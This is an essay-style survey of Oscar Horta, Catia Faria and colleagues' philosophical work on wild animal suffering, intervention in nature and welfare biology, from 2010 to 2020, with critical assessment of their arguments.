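# Oscar Horta, Catia Faria and the Study of Wild Animal Suffering in Spain, Portugal and Latin America

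## The problem and its first Spanish-language treatment, to 2010

Wild animal suffering is the harm done to animals living outside human control, mainly by natural causes such as hunger, disease, weather, parasites and predation. The philosophers Oscar Horta and Catia Faria argue that people have moral reasons to do something about it. Horta, born in Vigo in 1974, teaches at the University of Santiago de Compostela and has campaigned for animals since the 1990s. Faria, who is Portuguese, was also at Santiago in 2010 and now works at the Complutense University of Madrid. A small group of mostly Spanish, Portuguese and Brazilian philosophers has joined them in studying the subject.

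Most of the literature on how humans should treat animals is about farms, laboratories and zoos, where humans do the harm and could stop. In the wild there is usually nobody to blame. Any remedy would be intervention in nature, meaning deliberate action that changes natural processes, here to benefit the animals affected. The basic argument, as Neira (2023) puts it in *Why Preventing Predation Can Be a Morally Right Cause for Effective Altruism?*, is that if the interests of sentient animals matter, there are at least *pro tanto* reasons to prevent the harms they suffer. A *pro tanto* reason counts in favour of acting but can be outweighed by stronger reasons against it. Neira lists writers on the problem from Peter Singer in 1975 to the 2020s, so it was already being discussed before Horta wrote about it.

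Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Because nobody can observe another animal's experience directly, Horta (2010) relies on three kinds of evidence for sentience in *La desconsideración de los animales no humanos en la bioética*. First, many animals react to injury much as humans do, and behave flexibly in ways that consciousness would explain. Second, feeling is useful to a creature that can move away from danger and towards food, so it is less surprising in animals than in plants. Third, many animals have centralised nervous systems, pain receptors and natural painkillers like those of humans. Horta concludes that vertebrates and a great many invertebrates are sentient. He leaves out sponges, which have no nervous system, and starfish, jellyfish and their relatives, whose nervous systems are not centralised.

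In the same article, Horta defines speciesism as the unjustified worse consideration of those who do not belong to a certain species. Because "unjustified" is part of the definition, calling a view speciesist requires showing that the difference in treatment lacks a good reason. Horta tries to show this by rejecting the reasons usually given. People who put humans first usually appeal to capacities such as reason and language, or to relations such as affection and solidarity. But infants and some people with cognitive disabilities lack these capacities, and neglected orphans and people held in slavery lack these relations. Anyone who thinks these humans deserve full consideration therefore cannot make it depend on either. One could still insist that being human matters in itself, but Horta regards this as assuming the conclusion.

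A person can accept all this, give up meat, and still think it is best to leave wild animals in peace. That thought often rests on what Horta calls the idyllic view of nature, the belief that wild animals mostly live good lives when humans leave them alone. Horta attacks this view in his main work of 2010.

### Animals in Spanish-language ethics before 2010

Horta had reason to think his potential readers knew little of the debate. A year earlier, Horta (2009) complained in *El neoaristotelismo y la consideración moral de los animales no humanos* that writers on the subject usually cited only the utilitarian Singer and the rights theorist Tom Regan, and often did not know the rest. Javier de Lucas, a legal philosopher at Valencia with no part in Horta's project, similarly wrote in *En el bicentenario de Darwin ¿Derechos de los animales no humanos?* that the question of animal rights often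 gets very superficial treatment, some of it from self-styled moral philosophers.

Horta searched twelve Spanish-language bioethics journals from 2004 to 2008 for articles on the moral consideration of animals. He found 20, eight of which dealt mainly with animal experiments. Ten had appeared in the *Revista de Bioética y Derecho*, which ran a regular section on animals, and seven in a single 2007 special issue of the Chilean *Acta Bioethica*. Three other journals had published one article each, and the remaining seven had published none. Most of the articles outside the *Revista* either treated animal experiments as justified or argued against giving animals moral consideration.

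Horta's survey does not give the total number of articles the twelve journals published, so the percentage about animals is unknown. The neglect was not uniquely Spanish, since he found no contribution on the subject in the international journal *Bioethics* over the same years. He also counted work on animals in general. The titles he lists concern laboratory animals, abandoned dogs, bullfights, animals in art and children's cruelty to pets, and none mentions hunger, disease or predation in the wild. The survey is therefore only indirect evidence about wild animal suffering, because a field that hardly discussed laboratory animals was unlikely to discuss wild ones.

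Writing on animals also appeared outside the bioethics journals. Jorge Riechmann's book *Todos los animales somos hermanos* was published in 2005, and Verdú and García (2010) cite it in *La ética animalista y su contribución al desarrollo social*. The applied-ethics journal *Dilemata* devoted its first issue, in 2009, to animals, as Dorado and Horta (2014) note in a review of the field.

### The 2010 issue of *Télos*

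*Télos*, a journal of utilitarian studies for Spain, Portugal and Latin America, devoted its entire first issue of 2010 to animals and speciesism. The issue came out a little after its printed date, since one footnote cites a web page consulted in February 2011. Horta's presentation, *La ética y los animales* (2010), introduces six articles and a book review. Elisa Aaltola examines three standard arguments against the individual value of animals, Walter Sánchez Suárez asks how to tell which beings are conscious, and Luís García Soto, who had supervised Horta's doctoral thesis, rereads Aristotle on animals. Two of the six articles are about harm in the wild.

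Daniel Dorado, then at the Carlos III University of Madrid, contributed an annotated bibliography, the first of several he would compile. *La consideración moral de los animales no humanos* (Dorado 2010) counts more than a thousand academic works on the subject over forty years. Dorado summarises 27 books, from a British collection of 1972 to one by the American lawyer Gary Francione in 2008. Twenty-six of them first appeared in English and one in Italian. He records Spanish translations of only three, two by Singer and one arguing that animals have no rights, so a Spanish reader without English could not have followed the debate.

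Dorado also considers it speciesist to favour intervening in human lives to reduce suffering but refuse to do the same for wild animals. He says people who reject speciesism in theory usually overlook this form of it.

Faria's contribution, a Portuguese-language review of a book by the philosopher Tzachi Zamir, is about the use of animals by humans. Zamir holds that one can oppose the exploitation of animals and still believe that humans matter more. In *Especismo e libertação animal*, Faria (2010) finds the argument circular, because its chief merit is that it lets people keep speciesist intuitions that nobody has yet shown to be justified. She takes the familiar case of a lifeboat with room for a woman or a dog and replaces the dog with a slave. Many people in eighteenth-century America would have felt sure whom to save, but their certainty would not have justified the choice.

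Faria does not discuss wild animals in the review, but Zamir's view has consequences for them. In the passage she quotes, promoting even trivial human interests comes before promoting the interests of animals. Under that rule, people must stop harming animals but would hardly ever have to help one that was starving in the snow. Faria also did not yet fully agree with Horta. One of her objections to keeping pets is that domestication takes animals out of their natural environment and distorts their biological needs, which is in tension with an article in the same issue on how bad that environment is.

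### Sapontzis on predation

The issue also carried the first Spanish translation of *Predation* (Sapontzis, 1984), an essay by the American philosopher Steve Sapontzis. Dorado was one of the two translators. In April 2010 he had recommended the original on a utilitarian web forum, in a post headed *"Predation" (Steve F. Sapontzis)*, as one of the first articles about ethical interventions in the wild. The translation appeared near the back of the issue, but it mattered to Spanish readers because Horta's own article was in English, with only an abstract in Spanish.

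Sapontzis (2010), in *La depredación*, answers an argument that critics of animal rights like to use:

1. Suppose humans had a duty to relieve avoidable animal suffering.
2. Animals suffer when other animals prey on them.
3. Humans would then have a duty to prevent predation.
4. Such a duty would be absurd.
5. So humans have no duty to relieve avoidable animal suffering.

He begins by rejecting two popular replies. The first is that a wolf does no wrong because it is not a moral agent, but a parent must still stop a toddler who torments a cat without knowing better. The second is that predators only follow their nature, but people do not defer to nature when the prey is their own child or pet.

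Sapontzis's own first reply is to ask what "absurd" means in step 4. A duty to prevent predation contradicts no law of logic. It does conflict with the environmental ethics of Aldo Leopold, who held that an act is right when it tends to preserve the biotic community, but far fewer people accept that principle than accept a duty of benevolence. A more serious worry is that stopping predators would starve them and let their prey multiply, which would increase suffering. Sapontzis therefore limits the duty to cases where preventing predation causes less suffering than it prevents. The duty already covers pet cats that kill birds, and it gives people a reason to look for methods in zoos and reserves, where they manage animals anyway. In his view, the duty stands even if nobody could end all predation, because an ideal can guide action without being attainable.

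If the critic still objects that preventing predation is impossible, Sapontzis answers that "ought implies can" blocks the inference to step 3, because no valid moral argument ends in a duty that nobody can carry out. Step 1 also covers only avoidable suffering, which excludes suffering that humans cannot prevent, so either way the duty it states survives.

This defeats the argument as an objection to animal rights, but it leaves open how often the condition on harm is met, and so how much anyone ought to do. In a footnote, Sapontzis guesses that, pets aside, activists will for some time do more good by working on the suffering that humans cause. Cowen (2003), in *Policing Nature*, called Sapontzis's treatment of the subject by far the longest and complained that it took no clear stance. The complaint is a little unfair, since a conditional duty is a stance, but the extent of the duty depends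 almost entirely on the condition, and Sapontzis has no evidence about that. Even Jalagania, in *The Ethics of Wild Animal Suffering*, a later doctoral thesis in favour of intervention, finds every existing response to the problem of predation inadequate.

### Horta's population argument

Predators make a vivid example and perhaps a misleading one, because attention goes to the lion and the gazelle. Horta (2010), in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, thinks that this is how the idyllic view survives. People picture large adult animals, often ones with few enemies, such as elephants and whales. Most animals are small and never reach adulthood. Horta builds on the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who wrote on animal suffering and evolution in 1995, and on Alan Dawrst, the pen name of the essayist Brian Tomasik. His argument has six steps:

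1. Most animals reproduce by having very many offspring, of whom few survive.
2. In a stable population, therefore, nearly all the young die before they can breed, most of them very early.
3. Many of these young are already sentient when they die.
4. They mostly starve or fall to predators, so their deaths hurt, and they have had little or no time for anything good.
5. Their lives thus contain more suffering than well-being, and they so outnumber the survivors that suffering exceeds happiness in nature as a whole.
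6. Anyone who gives animals' interests their due has a reason to intervene to reduce that suffering.

For the first two steps Horta uses the Verhulst equation, a standard model of population growth:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the size of the population, t is time, r is the reproductive rate, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can support. The term r-selection refers to having very many offspring, few of whom survive, and K-selection to having few and investing heavily in each. Horta treats a low K as if it meant poor survival among the young, but strictly K is only a limit on population size, and a population at that limit may lose many or few of its young. He grants that the two strategies are a simplification and that many animals mix them.

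This matters little to the argument, which depends only on how populations replace themselves. If a population stays the same size, each pair leaves on average two offspring that survive to breed, however many it produces, and the rest die. A bullfrog lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs and an American lobster about 8,500. According to Horta, r-selection is the general rule among invertebrates, which are by far the most numerous animals, and is common among fishes and amphibians.

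Steps 3 to 5 are harder, and Horta himself raises two objections to them. Many of these animals have very simple nervous systems and may not be sentient, and animals that live only minutes or days can suffer only a limited amount. He accepts that both points lower the estimate, but replies that so many more animals die than survive that suffering still predominates.

An invented case, offered purely as an illustration, shows how far numbers alone can carry that reply. In a stable population a pair has 2,000 young. Two survive to breed and 1,998 die. Let each early death contain an amount of suffering s, and let each survivor's life contain net well-being h. Suffering dominates only if

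1,998s > 2h, that is, if s > h/999.

This seems to favour Horta, since an early death need be only about a thousandth as bad as a survivor's life is good, but we cannot work out s from the mortality figure. If all 1,998 die as eggs that feel nothing, s is zero even though 99.9 per cent of the young have died. If only one in a hundred is sentient at death, each of those must suffer more than about h/10 for suffering to outweigh happiness. If instead all of them feel, and a survivor's life holds the equivalent of 100 good days, then h/999 is roughly two hours and twenty-four minutes of good life. A death that takes ten seconds outweighs that only if the pain is more than 800 times as intense as the pleasure. Being eaten alive may be that much worse than an ordinary day is good, but population biology cannot settle whether it is.

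Horta's own example has the same gap. He starts with about a million adult cod in the Gulf of Maine and supposes that each lays two million eggs, apparently counting males as well as females. He gives each egg a one-in-ten chance of becoming a young fish, and each young fish a one-in-ten chance of being sentient. He assumes that each sentient fish suffers for ten seconds before it dies, which gives a total of 200 billion seconds, or about 6,300 years, of suffering every time the population breeds.

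The figure counts only suffering, so it does not show that suffering exceeds happiness, which is the claim at issue. Divided among the million adults, it comes to about 2.3 days each. If each adult cod had two and a half days of equally intense pleasure between one spawning and the next, happiness would exceed suffering. Horta calls his assumptions extremely conservative, and they are. If the assumed duration were ten minutes instead of ten seconds, the 2.3 days would become 139. Whether suffering exceeds happiness therefore depends on guesses about duration, intensity and fish consciousness that nobody could check in 2010. Horta restated the argument in a 2015 article, and in 2019 Ng, writing with Zach Groff, corrected his own earlier case for the predominance of suffering.

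Disvalue is whatever makes a state of affairs worse. On many views it includes premature death as well as pain, because death takes away the good things an animal could have had. Horta mentions this view but does not rely on it. Counting death this way would give early deaths more weight, but only for animals that are already sentient, and only to the extent that their later lives would have been worth living.

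Horta says that uncertainty about step 5 weakens step 6 less than one might expect. If people can cure a sick animal without causing worse harm elsewhere, they have a reason to do it even if most of its neighbours are thriving. The overall balance of happiness and misery matters for larger choices. Someone who simply adds up well-being might hesitate to change an ecosystem that contains more happiness than misery, and might even want to preserve it for that reason. Horta is sympathetic to views that put the worst-off first, and on those views the total matters much less.

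Horta expects two objections, that intervention is dangerous and that humans have no right to it. He answers that people constantly intervene in nature for farms, mines and buildings, and to conserve species and landscapes, with few objections. If humans were the ones dying, he writes, nobody would call it too dangerous to alter an ecosystem to save them. That overstates the case, since people do oppose dams and drainage schemes that others need. The charge of speciesism fits critics who accept a risk for the sake of humans but refuse the same risk for the sake of animals, not those who fear that intervention will leave the animals themselves worse off. Sapontzis made his duty conditional on avoiding that outcome. In the abstract of his article, Horta says that only a speciesist could reject his conclusion, which makes no allowance for this second kind of critic.

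Horta's practical proposals are more cautious. People could already feed animals in severe winters, treat some diseases and change human practices that make things worse. These measures would help only a few animals and would not reduce mass early death, so he does not make them the priority. He wants open discussion of the problem, more activism against speciesism (kept clearly separate from environmentalism), and research into which interventions could work.

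## The 2015 journal issues and Faria's doctoral thesis, 2011 to 2016

The discussion that Horta asked for in 2010 began at his own university, where the philosophy journal *Ágora* devoted its second issue of 2011 to the problem of evil in nature. Horta explains in *Introducción* (2011) that the old version of this problem is theological. Believers in a benevolent creator often say that suffering helps moral agents to develop, but this cannot justify the suffering of animals. In Horta's practical version, if natural processes do animals a great deal of harm, people have a reason to reduce it, whatever its cause.

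Horta, Faria, the Basque doctoral student Mikel Torres and the Brazilian philosopher Luciano Cunha all wrote for the issue. Ángel Longueira contributed an argument that avoids Horta's difficulty about adding up happiness and suffering. He holds that a satisfied desire leaves the world no better than if the desire had never existed, while a frustrated desire leaves it worse. On this view, nature cannot have a positive balance, however many animals thrive. A serious drawback is that the view also implies that a happy human life with one frustrated wish is worse than no life at all.

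Two bibliographies give an idea of how few people were writing about the subject. In *Cambio de paradigma*, Dorado and Horta (2014) list articles and books on the moral consideration of animals written in Spanish since 2009, excluding translations and single book chapters. Their list has 27 works from 2011 and 2012, not counting one that appears twice. Judging by their titles, five are about harm in nature or the conflict between environmentalism and concern for animals, one each by Horta, Faria, Torres, Longueira and Dorado.

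Dorado (2015), in *Ethical Interventions in the Wild*, annotates the English-language literature on helping wild animals and lists 21 works in other languages. The same five people and Cunha wrote or co-wrote 16 of them. Horta helped Dorado with the bibliography, so it may cover their circle more fully than it covers other writers. Even so, half a dozen people wrote most of the literature in Spanish and Portuguese.

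### Animal Ethics and UPF-CAE

In 2012 Horta co-founded Animal Ethics, an organisation that campaigns against speciesism and researches neglected questions about animals, including those in the wild. Its membership overlapped with the academic group. Dorado, for example, listed an Animal Ethics contact address in the 2014 bibliography.

The group's base in Barcelona, the UPF-Centre for Animal Ethics (UPF-CAE), began as a study group. According to the centre's *Our mission*, its founding members first met in 2014, when they also advised the city's Animal Protection Office. Pompeu Fabra University approved the present centre in December 2015. The centre's social media account describes Núria Almiron, a professor of communication, as a co-founder. She now directs the centre with Paula Casal, of the law department, who was one of Faria's supervisors.

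Over ten years, the centre's researchers supervised 56 master's projects and doctoral theses on animal ethics in general, according to UPF (2025). The campaigns the university mentions are against bullfighting, zoos, factory farms and animal experiments, so the figure is weak evidence of interest in wild animal suffering.

### The double issue of *Relations*

Faria was a doctoral student and Eze Paez a postdoctoral researcher at Pompeu Fabra before the university approved the centre. In 2015 they edited two issues on wild animal suffering and intervention in nature for *Relations. Beyond Anthropocentrism*, an English-language journal based in Milan. With *Animals in Need*, Faria and Paez (2015) hoped to raise awareness of the problem and encourage research on it.

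Animal Ethics (2015) counted 18 new pieces and described both editors as its activists. Three more of its members also contributed. The count reaches 18 only by including the editorial, two interviews, a book review, Dorado's bibliography and a report on Animal Ethics itself. The rest are eight full articles and two debates, each with a paper and a reply. The main dissenters were Clare Palmer and Stijn Bruers, and an editor wrote the reply to each.

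The opening article, Horta's *The Problem of Evil in Nature* (2015), revises his Spanish paper from *Ágora*. It keeps the population argument of 2010, that most animals die young and painfully, and gives it a more general explanation. Pleasure and pain steer animals towards what they need, but natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, happy or not. Since food and space are limited, far more animals come into existence than can survive, so we should expect mass early death from any evolutionary process under scarcity.

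Horta also sets out how much depends on one's theory of value. A utilitarian adds up happiness and suffering, so for a utilitarian nature is bad overall only if suffering is greater. Several other views reach that verdict more easily:

- Egalitarians think it bad in itself that some individuals are much worse off than others.
- Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off.
- Sufficientarians think an outcome cannot be good if some individuals fall below a minimum.
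- Negative consequentialists hold that no amount of happiness makes up for suffering.

On any of these views, the state of nature could be very bad even if happiness exceeded suffering. This is the revision's most useful point, because the 2010 argument depended on a sum of happiness and suffering that nobody could check.

Horta now also relies on the harm of death, which he had only mentioned in 2010. He argues that an animal can lose a good future without having any idea of it, and concludes that so many early deaths make the balance of good and bad in nature even worse. But a newly hatched fish that escapes one predator will probably meet another or starve within days. If the rest of its life would have been as bad as Horta says such lives are, death deprives it of very little. Early deaths add a great deal of harm only if one compares them with the long adult lives that hardly any of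 these animals could have had.

His other addition is a reply to holism, the view that wholes such as ecosystems have value and individuals matter only for what they contribute. Horta points out that holists do not apply this view to people. If they did, they would have to favour killing humans on a massive scale to protect ecosystems. He also argues that philosophers who value both ecosystems and individuals must accept that the suffering of trillions of animals outweighs the ecosystems at some point. That seems right if an ecosystem's value is finite, though it leaves open whether suffering in the actual world has passed that point.

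Horta's biological argument has changed less. In a footnote, he uses the terms r-selection and K-selection without endorsing the theory behind them, which biologists had criticised. He now admits that some deaths are quick and that some of the young have time to enjoy themselves, but he still replies that the numbers are huge. He does not attempt another estimate like the one for cod, so the old doubts about how long and how intensely the animals suffer remain.

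The next three articles deal with objections. Torres (2015), in *The Case for Intervention in Nature on Behalf of Animals*, examines eight arguments against intervening and defends Sapontzis's conditional duty to prevent predation. He answers the objection that people don't know the consequences of intervening by arguing that they know just as little about the consequences of doing nothing. Cunha (2015) argues that natural harms to sentient beings vastly outweigh the good in their lives, and that the supposed intrinsic value of non-sentient natural things does not defeat the case for helping. Julia Ramil accepts that diversity may have some value but holds, in Faria and Paez's summary, that well-being overrides it when actual harms exceed future benefits.

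Torres thanks Horta and Faria for comments on his draft, and Cunha thanks Horta and both editors. In *Refusing Help and Inflicting Harm*, Paez criticises the environmental philosophers Albert Schweitzer, Paul Taylor and J. Baird Callicott for failing to show that ecosystems or species have a value that can outweigh animals' well-being.

### Palmer and Faria on the duty to help

Palmer (2015), in *Against the View That We Are Normally Required to Assist Wild Animals*, denies that people normally have a duty to help animals in the wild. She agrees with the editors that sentient animals matter morally and that people may help them. She does not appeal to the value of wildness. Nor does she think ignorance is a good excuse for inaction in general, since vaccinating animals against very painful diseases, or giving contraceptives to fast-growing populations, could well prevent more suffering than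 it caused.

Her position is a relational account, on which duties to help an animal depend on ties to it or on having caused its need. It runs as follows:

1. People have a duty not to harm any sentient being, that is, not to make it worse off than it would have been without them.
2. They have no general duty to make others better off at their own expense.
3. They can acquire special duties to help, for instance by making someone dependent and vulnerable. Parents do this by having a child, and breeders by breeding a dog.
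4. People usually have no such tie to wild animals and have not caused their suffering.
5. So people are usually not required to help wild animals, although they may.

Step 2 looks harsh when the victims are human. Palmer wants to keep the duty to help suffering strangers abroad, so she argues that social and economic structures link virtually all people, benefiting some while making others suffer.

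Faria (2015), in *Disentangling Obligations of Assistance*, objects that this does not establish a duty to help humans in need. Nobody causes an earthquake, and many diseases have no human cause, so on Palmer's account it seems that nobody would have to help the victims. The comparison with parents does not support Palmer's account either. Parents may owe more to their own children, but it does not follow that they owe nothing to another child who is dying of malaria.

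A relational account can answer much of this. Someone who has profited from an arrangement that keeps others poor may owe them something, and can meet part of that obligation by helping after an earthquake that neither side caused. Poverty also affects who dies in earthquakes. But Palmer writes of "virtually all people", which leaves room for exceptions. Suppose a flood strikes an island whose inhabitants have never had contact with the outside world. Palmer must either deny that the crew of a passing ship has a duty to rescue them, which few would accept, or admit a duty that does not depend on ties. If she admits it for the islanders, she needs a reason not to extend it to animals in the same flood.

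Faria's charge of speciesism starts from other ties that Palmer suggested in earlier work, such as communication, economic reciprocity and membership of families and political communities. Some humans cannot communicate or reciprocate, and some have no family. Faria argues that if people must still help these humans but need not help wild animals, the difference in obligation depends on species rather than on relations.

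This is the objection Palmer can answer best. A person who cannot speak is still a citizen, and usually somebody's daughter or neighbour, so the account covers nearly everyone Faria has in mind. It also covers a pet dog but not a wolf, though neither is human. Palmer is open to the charge of treating some individuals worse because of their species only if she exempts a human with no ties from the same test.

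Faria also considers whether the duty among humans could be based on equality. If it were, wild animals would have a strong claim, because they are among the worst off. Palmer does not appeal to equality in the paper, so this reading does little to weaken her argument.

Faria's last objection is that Palmer gives relations too much weight. A broken leg hurts as much whether a falling tree or a person causes it, and the victim has the same interest in relief. Palmer could reply that the strength of an interest does not determine who must satisfy it, just as a creditor's need does not determine who owes the money. So Faria imagines a choice in which helping more people requires no extra sacrifice. Button A would make all humans immune to every lethal form of cancer. Button B would do the same only for those with whom we have the relevant ties. Pressing either requires the same sacrifice, and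 the agent may also press neither. On Palmer's view, we must press B but need not press A, even though A helps everyone B helps and others too.

If ties connect virtually all people, the two buttons will in practice immunise almost the same people. Still, the case shows a weakness in step 2. Palmer denies a general duty to help because helping imposes on the agent. When pressing A imposes no more on the agent than pressing B, that is no reason to leave anyone out. I can see no good answer to this within the strict version of her account.

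In 2013 Palmer suggested a weaker version, in which people might have duties to those with whom they have no ties, but much weaker ones. Faria calls this a completely different view and thinks it is the one Palmer's arguments support. It allows people to do more for their own children and pets, but it requires them to press button A and to vaccinate wild animals when that is cheap and safe.

Faria argues that because wild animals suffer so much, the benefits of intervening will usually be much greater than the costs. This does not follow, because the size of a problem is no guide to the cost of reducing it, and in 2015 nobody knew how to prevent the early deaths that make up most of Horta's total.

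Palmer sees a different difficulty for her own view. Climate change already affects many wild animals, so humans may now have ties to most of them. She accepts that these ties could create duties, though weaker ones than breeders have, and only where help would work. Even so, the duties would cover only harm that humans helped cause. Fish produced far more young than could survive long before humans existed, so a duty based on climate change would not cover that suffering.

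### Bruers and Paez on predation

Bruers, then at Ghent University, rejects speciesism but still thinks that predators may hunt. He is not satisfied with the usual explanation, that predators are not moral agents, because he would still let dolphins eat fish if they became a little more intelligent and acquired a full sense of morality. He has similar intuitions that people may walk about even if they crush sentient insects, and that animals may have thousands of young even if most of the young live miserably.

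Bruers (2015) proposes the 3-N principle in *The Predation and Procreation Problems* to explain all of these. A behaviour is permissible, however harmful, if it is natural, normal and necessary. "Natural" means that it arose through blind evolution, "normal" that it is common, and "necessary" that individuals and populations need it to survive. Hunting by lions meets all three conditions. Meat-eating by humans is not necessary, because they can live without it. Taking someone's organs by force to save a patient is not natural, and neither is killing animals with cars. A harmful new behaviour that only a few animals had evolved would not yet be normal.

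Bruers bases the principle on the value of biodiversity, which he defines as the variation that evolution produces directly, without intelligent design. Stopping one lion from hunting would barely reduce biodiversity. But he thinks a duty to stop one predator commits us to stopping all predators in similar situations, which would greatly reduce it. This step is doubtful because Sapontzis's duty applies only where intervention prevents more suffering than it causes, so someone could accept it for a pet cat without accepting it for every lion.

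Bruers also allows large exceptions. People may protect prey if they want to, and Bruers adds in a footnote that they have a duty to intervene once feasible alternatives exist, such as healthy vegan food for predators.

In *Intuitions Gone Astray*, his reply to Bruers, Paez (2015) grants for the sake of argument that biodiversity has value but denies that it can have as much as Bruers claims. Biodiversity as Bruers defines it can never fall below zero, whereas well-being can, and Paez assumes that it is below zero for most wild animals. Evolution can also make up for lost biodiversity later. Paez argues that genetically reprogramming predators to eat plants, together with contraception and vaccination, would lift a vast number of animals out of lives not worth living, and that losing some biodiversity would matter little by comparison.

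This argument skips some steps. The fact that biodiversity has no negative values doesn't settle how much a given loss of it matters compared with a given amount of suffering. Paez's assumption about most wild animals also comes from the population argument, so it is uncertain in the same ways. And ending predation alone would leave most of the young to starve, so much of the reduction in suffering would have to come from contraception.

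His imagined case is more persuasive. Natural disasters have left one species of predator in an ecosystem, and drought has killed most of its prey. A herd of another species wanders in. The predators could survive by eating it, or people could reprogramme them to eat plants. Paez says the 3-N principle implies that we should let them hunt. He then replaces the herd with an unknown tribe of humans who have fled a famine and are too weak to defend themselves. Hardly anyone would let the humans be eaten to protect biodiversity. Paez argues that we are being speciesist if we would reprogramme the predators for the humans but not for the herd, and that our view is implausible if we would do it for neither.

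Bruers might reply, drawing on his own footnote, that hunting is no longer necessary once people can reprogramme predators, so they should save both the humans and the herd. But his definition of biodiversity gives no value to genetically modified forms of life, so he would have to accept the loss that the principle was meant to prevent.

Bruers has since moved much closer to Paez's view. Bruers, Koskensilta and colleagues (2024) argue that humanity could phase out predation by using biotechnology to turn carnivorous species into herbivores. They prefer this to other ways of ending predation partly because they think it is the most likely to preserve biodiversity.

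### McMahan and Faria's thesis

The first *Relations* issue also included *Making a Difference on Behalf of Animals Living in the Wild* (Faria, 2015), an interview with Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher at Oxford. McMahan had brought the subject to a wide audience in 2010 with "The Meat Eaters", a *New York Times* article about the suffering that predators cause. When Faria asked what had led him to the subject, he replied, "It was discussions with Oscar Horta". Horta had raised the issue with him, McMahan then wrote about it for a blog in North Carolina, and the newspaper picked up the piece from there.

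McMahan argued in the interview that if people should not cause animal suffering because it matters, then suffering with other causes is also bad and there is a reason to prevent it. This gives a reason to help, but Palmer could accept that the suffering is bad and still deny that anyone has a duty to prevent it. McMahan also conceded that concentrating on predation may have been a tactical mistake, since fewer people would object to treating disease or relieving hunger. He advised young academics who wanted to help wild animals to publish on the problem and write doctoral theses about it.

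Faria defended her doctoral thesis, *Animal Ethics Goes Wild*, at Pompeu Fabra on 15 March 2016. Her supervisors were Casal, Horta and João Cardoso Rosas of the University of Minho in Portugal. The examiners were McMahan, Genoveva Martí of the University of Barcelona and Alasdair Cochrane of the University of Sheffield.

The UPF-Centre for Animal Ethics' *First dissertation on helping animals in the wild* (2016) described Faria's thesis as the first PhD thesis on the ethics of the subject. The centre cited no search of earlier theses, and Faria sat on its board. It also took the thesis as a sign of growing concern for the topic, but the thesis is limited evidence of that because one of her supervisors had introduced one of her examiners to the problem. Martí and Cochrane, however, had not contributed to the double issue.

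## Welfare biology and the dispute with environmentalism, 2017 to 2020

By the time Faria defended her thesis, the group's moral argument depended on facts that philosophers could not supply, because it supported helping wild animals only where this would do more good than harm. Between 2017 and 2020, Horta, Faria and Animal Ethics promoted welfare biology, a new science that would provide those facts by studying how well or badly the lives of sentient animals go, including those in the wild, and what affects their welfare.

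They also wanted welfare biology to be recognised as a university discipline. Animal Ethics' *Welfare biology* argues that research by advocates can never be as deep as research in academic departments and seldom has as much influence on policy.

### Ng's proposal and its correction

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed welfare biology in 1995 to study which animals are capable of welfare, whether their welfare is positive or negative, and how people can increase it. He concluded that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. He based this partly on the huge number of animals that die young, an argument Horta later made too, and partly on a mathematical model of evolution.

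The model contained a mistake, which Ng himself helped to correct in Groff and Ng (2019), *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom*. It treats enjoyment as a reward for reproducing and suffering as a penalty for failing to. A larger gap between the two is a stronger incentive, but both feelings use up an organism's resources. Let E be the enjoyment of each animal that reproduces, S the suffering of each that fails, n the number of failures per success, and C_E and C_S the costs of producing the two feelings. Ng assumed that enjoyment and suffering are equally hard to produce, and that each extra unit of cost buys less feeling than the one before (in mathematical terms, the functions are concave). Natural selection then favours the point at which

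nE′(C_E) = S′(C_S)

where the prime marks the extra feeling that a little more cost would buy. If failure is common, the cost of suffering falls on many animals, so each failure suffers less than each success enjoys. Ng saw this in 1995 but thought that the number of failures would more than make up for it, so that nS > E.

A concave relation between feeling and cost does not guarantee that total suffering exceeds total enjoyment. In Groff and Ng's counterexample, feeling equals cost to the power ¾, so each success's enjoyment is n³ times each failure's suffering, where n is the number of failures per success. If n is 1,000, total enjoyment is a million times total suffering. With a power of ½ the totals are equal, and with ¼ suffering is 100 times enjoyment, though all three functions are concave. Suffering is sure to exceed enjoyment only if the square of the function is concave too, and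 Groff and Ng know of no evidence on whether it is.

They also try a logarithmic function, because perception often responds to stimuli in that way. When failures vastly outnumber successes, the average excess of suffering over enjoyment approaches

ln((αM + 1)/2)

where M is the amount an organism can spend on feelings and α sets how much feeling a given amount buys. Suffering dominates if αM is greater than 1. Groff and Ng tentatively read a large M as more intense experience, so the most intensely conscious animals may have the worst balance.

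This example is less reassuring about small animals than it seems. When n is large and αM falls below about 1, the formula gives suffering a negative cost, which is impossible. If we set the minimum cost at zero, the animals that fail do not suffer. So in species with very high mortality, enjoyment exceeds suffering almost only when the young that die do not suffer.

The correction leaves the balance of suffering and enjoyment unknown. It doesn't refute Horta's population argument, which doesn't depend on Ng's model. But it removes separate support for his conclusion, and it weakens his reply that suffering must predominate because the numbers are so large. In the model, each death involves less suffering when there are more deaths. Groff and Ng think nature fits this pattern, because animals with many young tend to have very short lives. This is only weak confirmation, since a short life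 also leaves less time for enjoyment.

Ng's result had spread further than many people realised. *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer* (2019), a plain-language account by Groff under the later surname Freitas-Groff, points out that writers often cited several sources for the claim that suffering predominates, all of which cited Ng. Groff and Ng include Horta's articles of 2010 and 2015 among the work that needs revising. Even so, Animal Ethics' *Introduction to wild animal suffering* (2020) says that suffering appears to outweigh happiness in the lives of many animals that die young, and its footnote cites Ng's 1995 paper but not the correction.

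As Horta had said in 2010, the overall balance matters when deciding whether to make large changes to nature, not whether to treat a sick animal. The correction therefore mainly weakens the case for reducing wild populations or destroying habitats. Groff and Ng advise people who care about wild animals to fund research and, until more is known, to support ordinary conservation.

The case for research becomes stronger, because a mistake about the balance could now make a well-meant policy harmful. But the research will be hard, because preference tests mostly show which of two conditions is better for an animal, not whether either makes its life worth living. Records of illness and death are only indirect evidence, and nobody knows which costs in the brain or body correspond to C_E and C_S.

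### What the new science would study

Faria and Horta (2020) introduced the proposal to students and scholars in *Welfare Biology*, a chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Animal Ethics*. According to the chapter's abstract, the science should determine the exact circumstances that affect the well-being of wild animals and establish how to carry out interventions that are safe, feasible and expected to do more good than harm.

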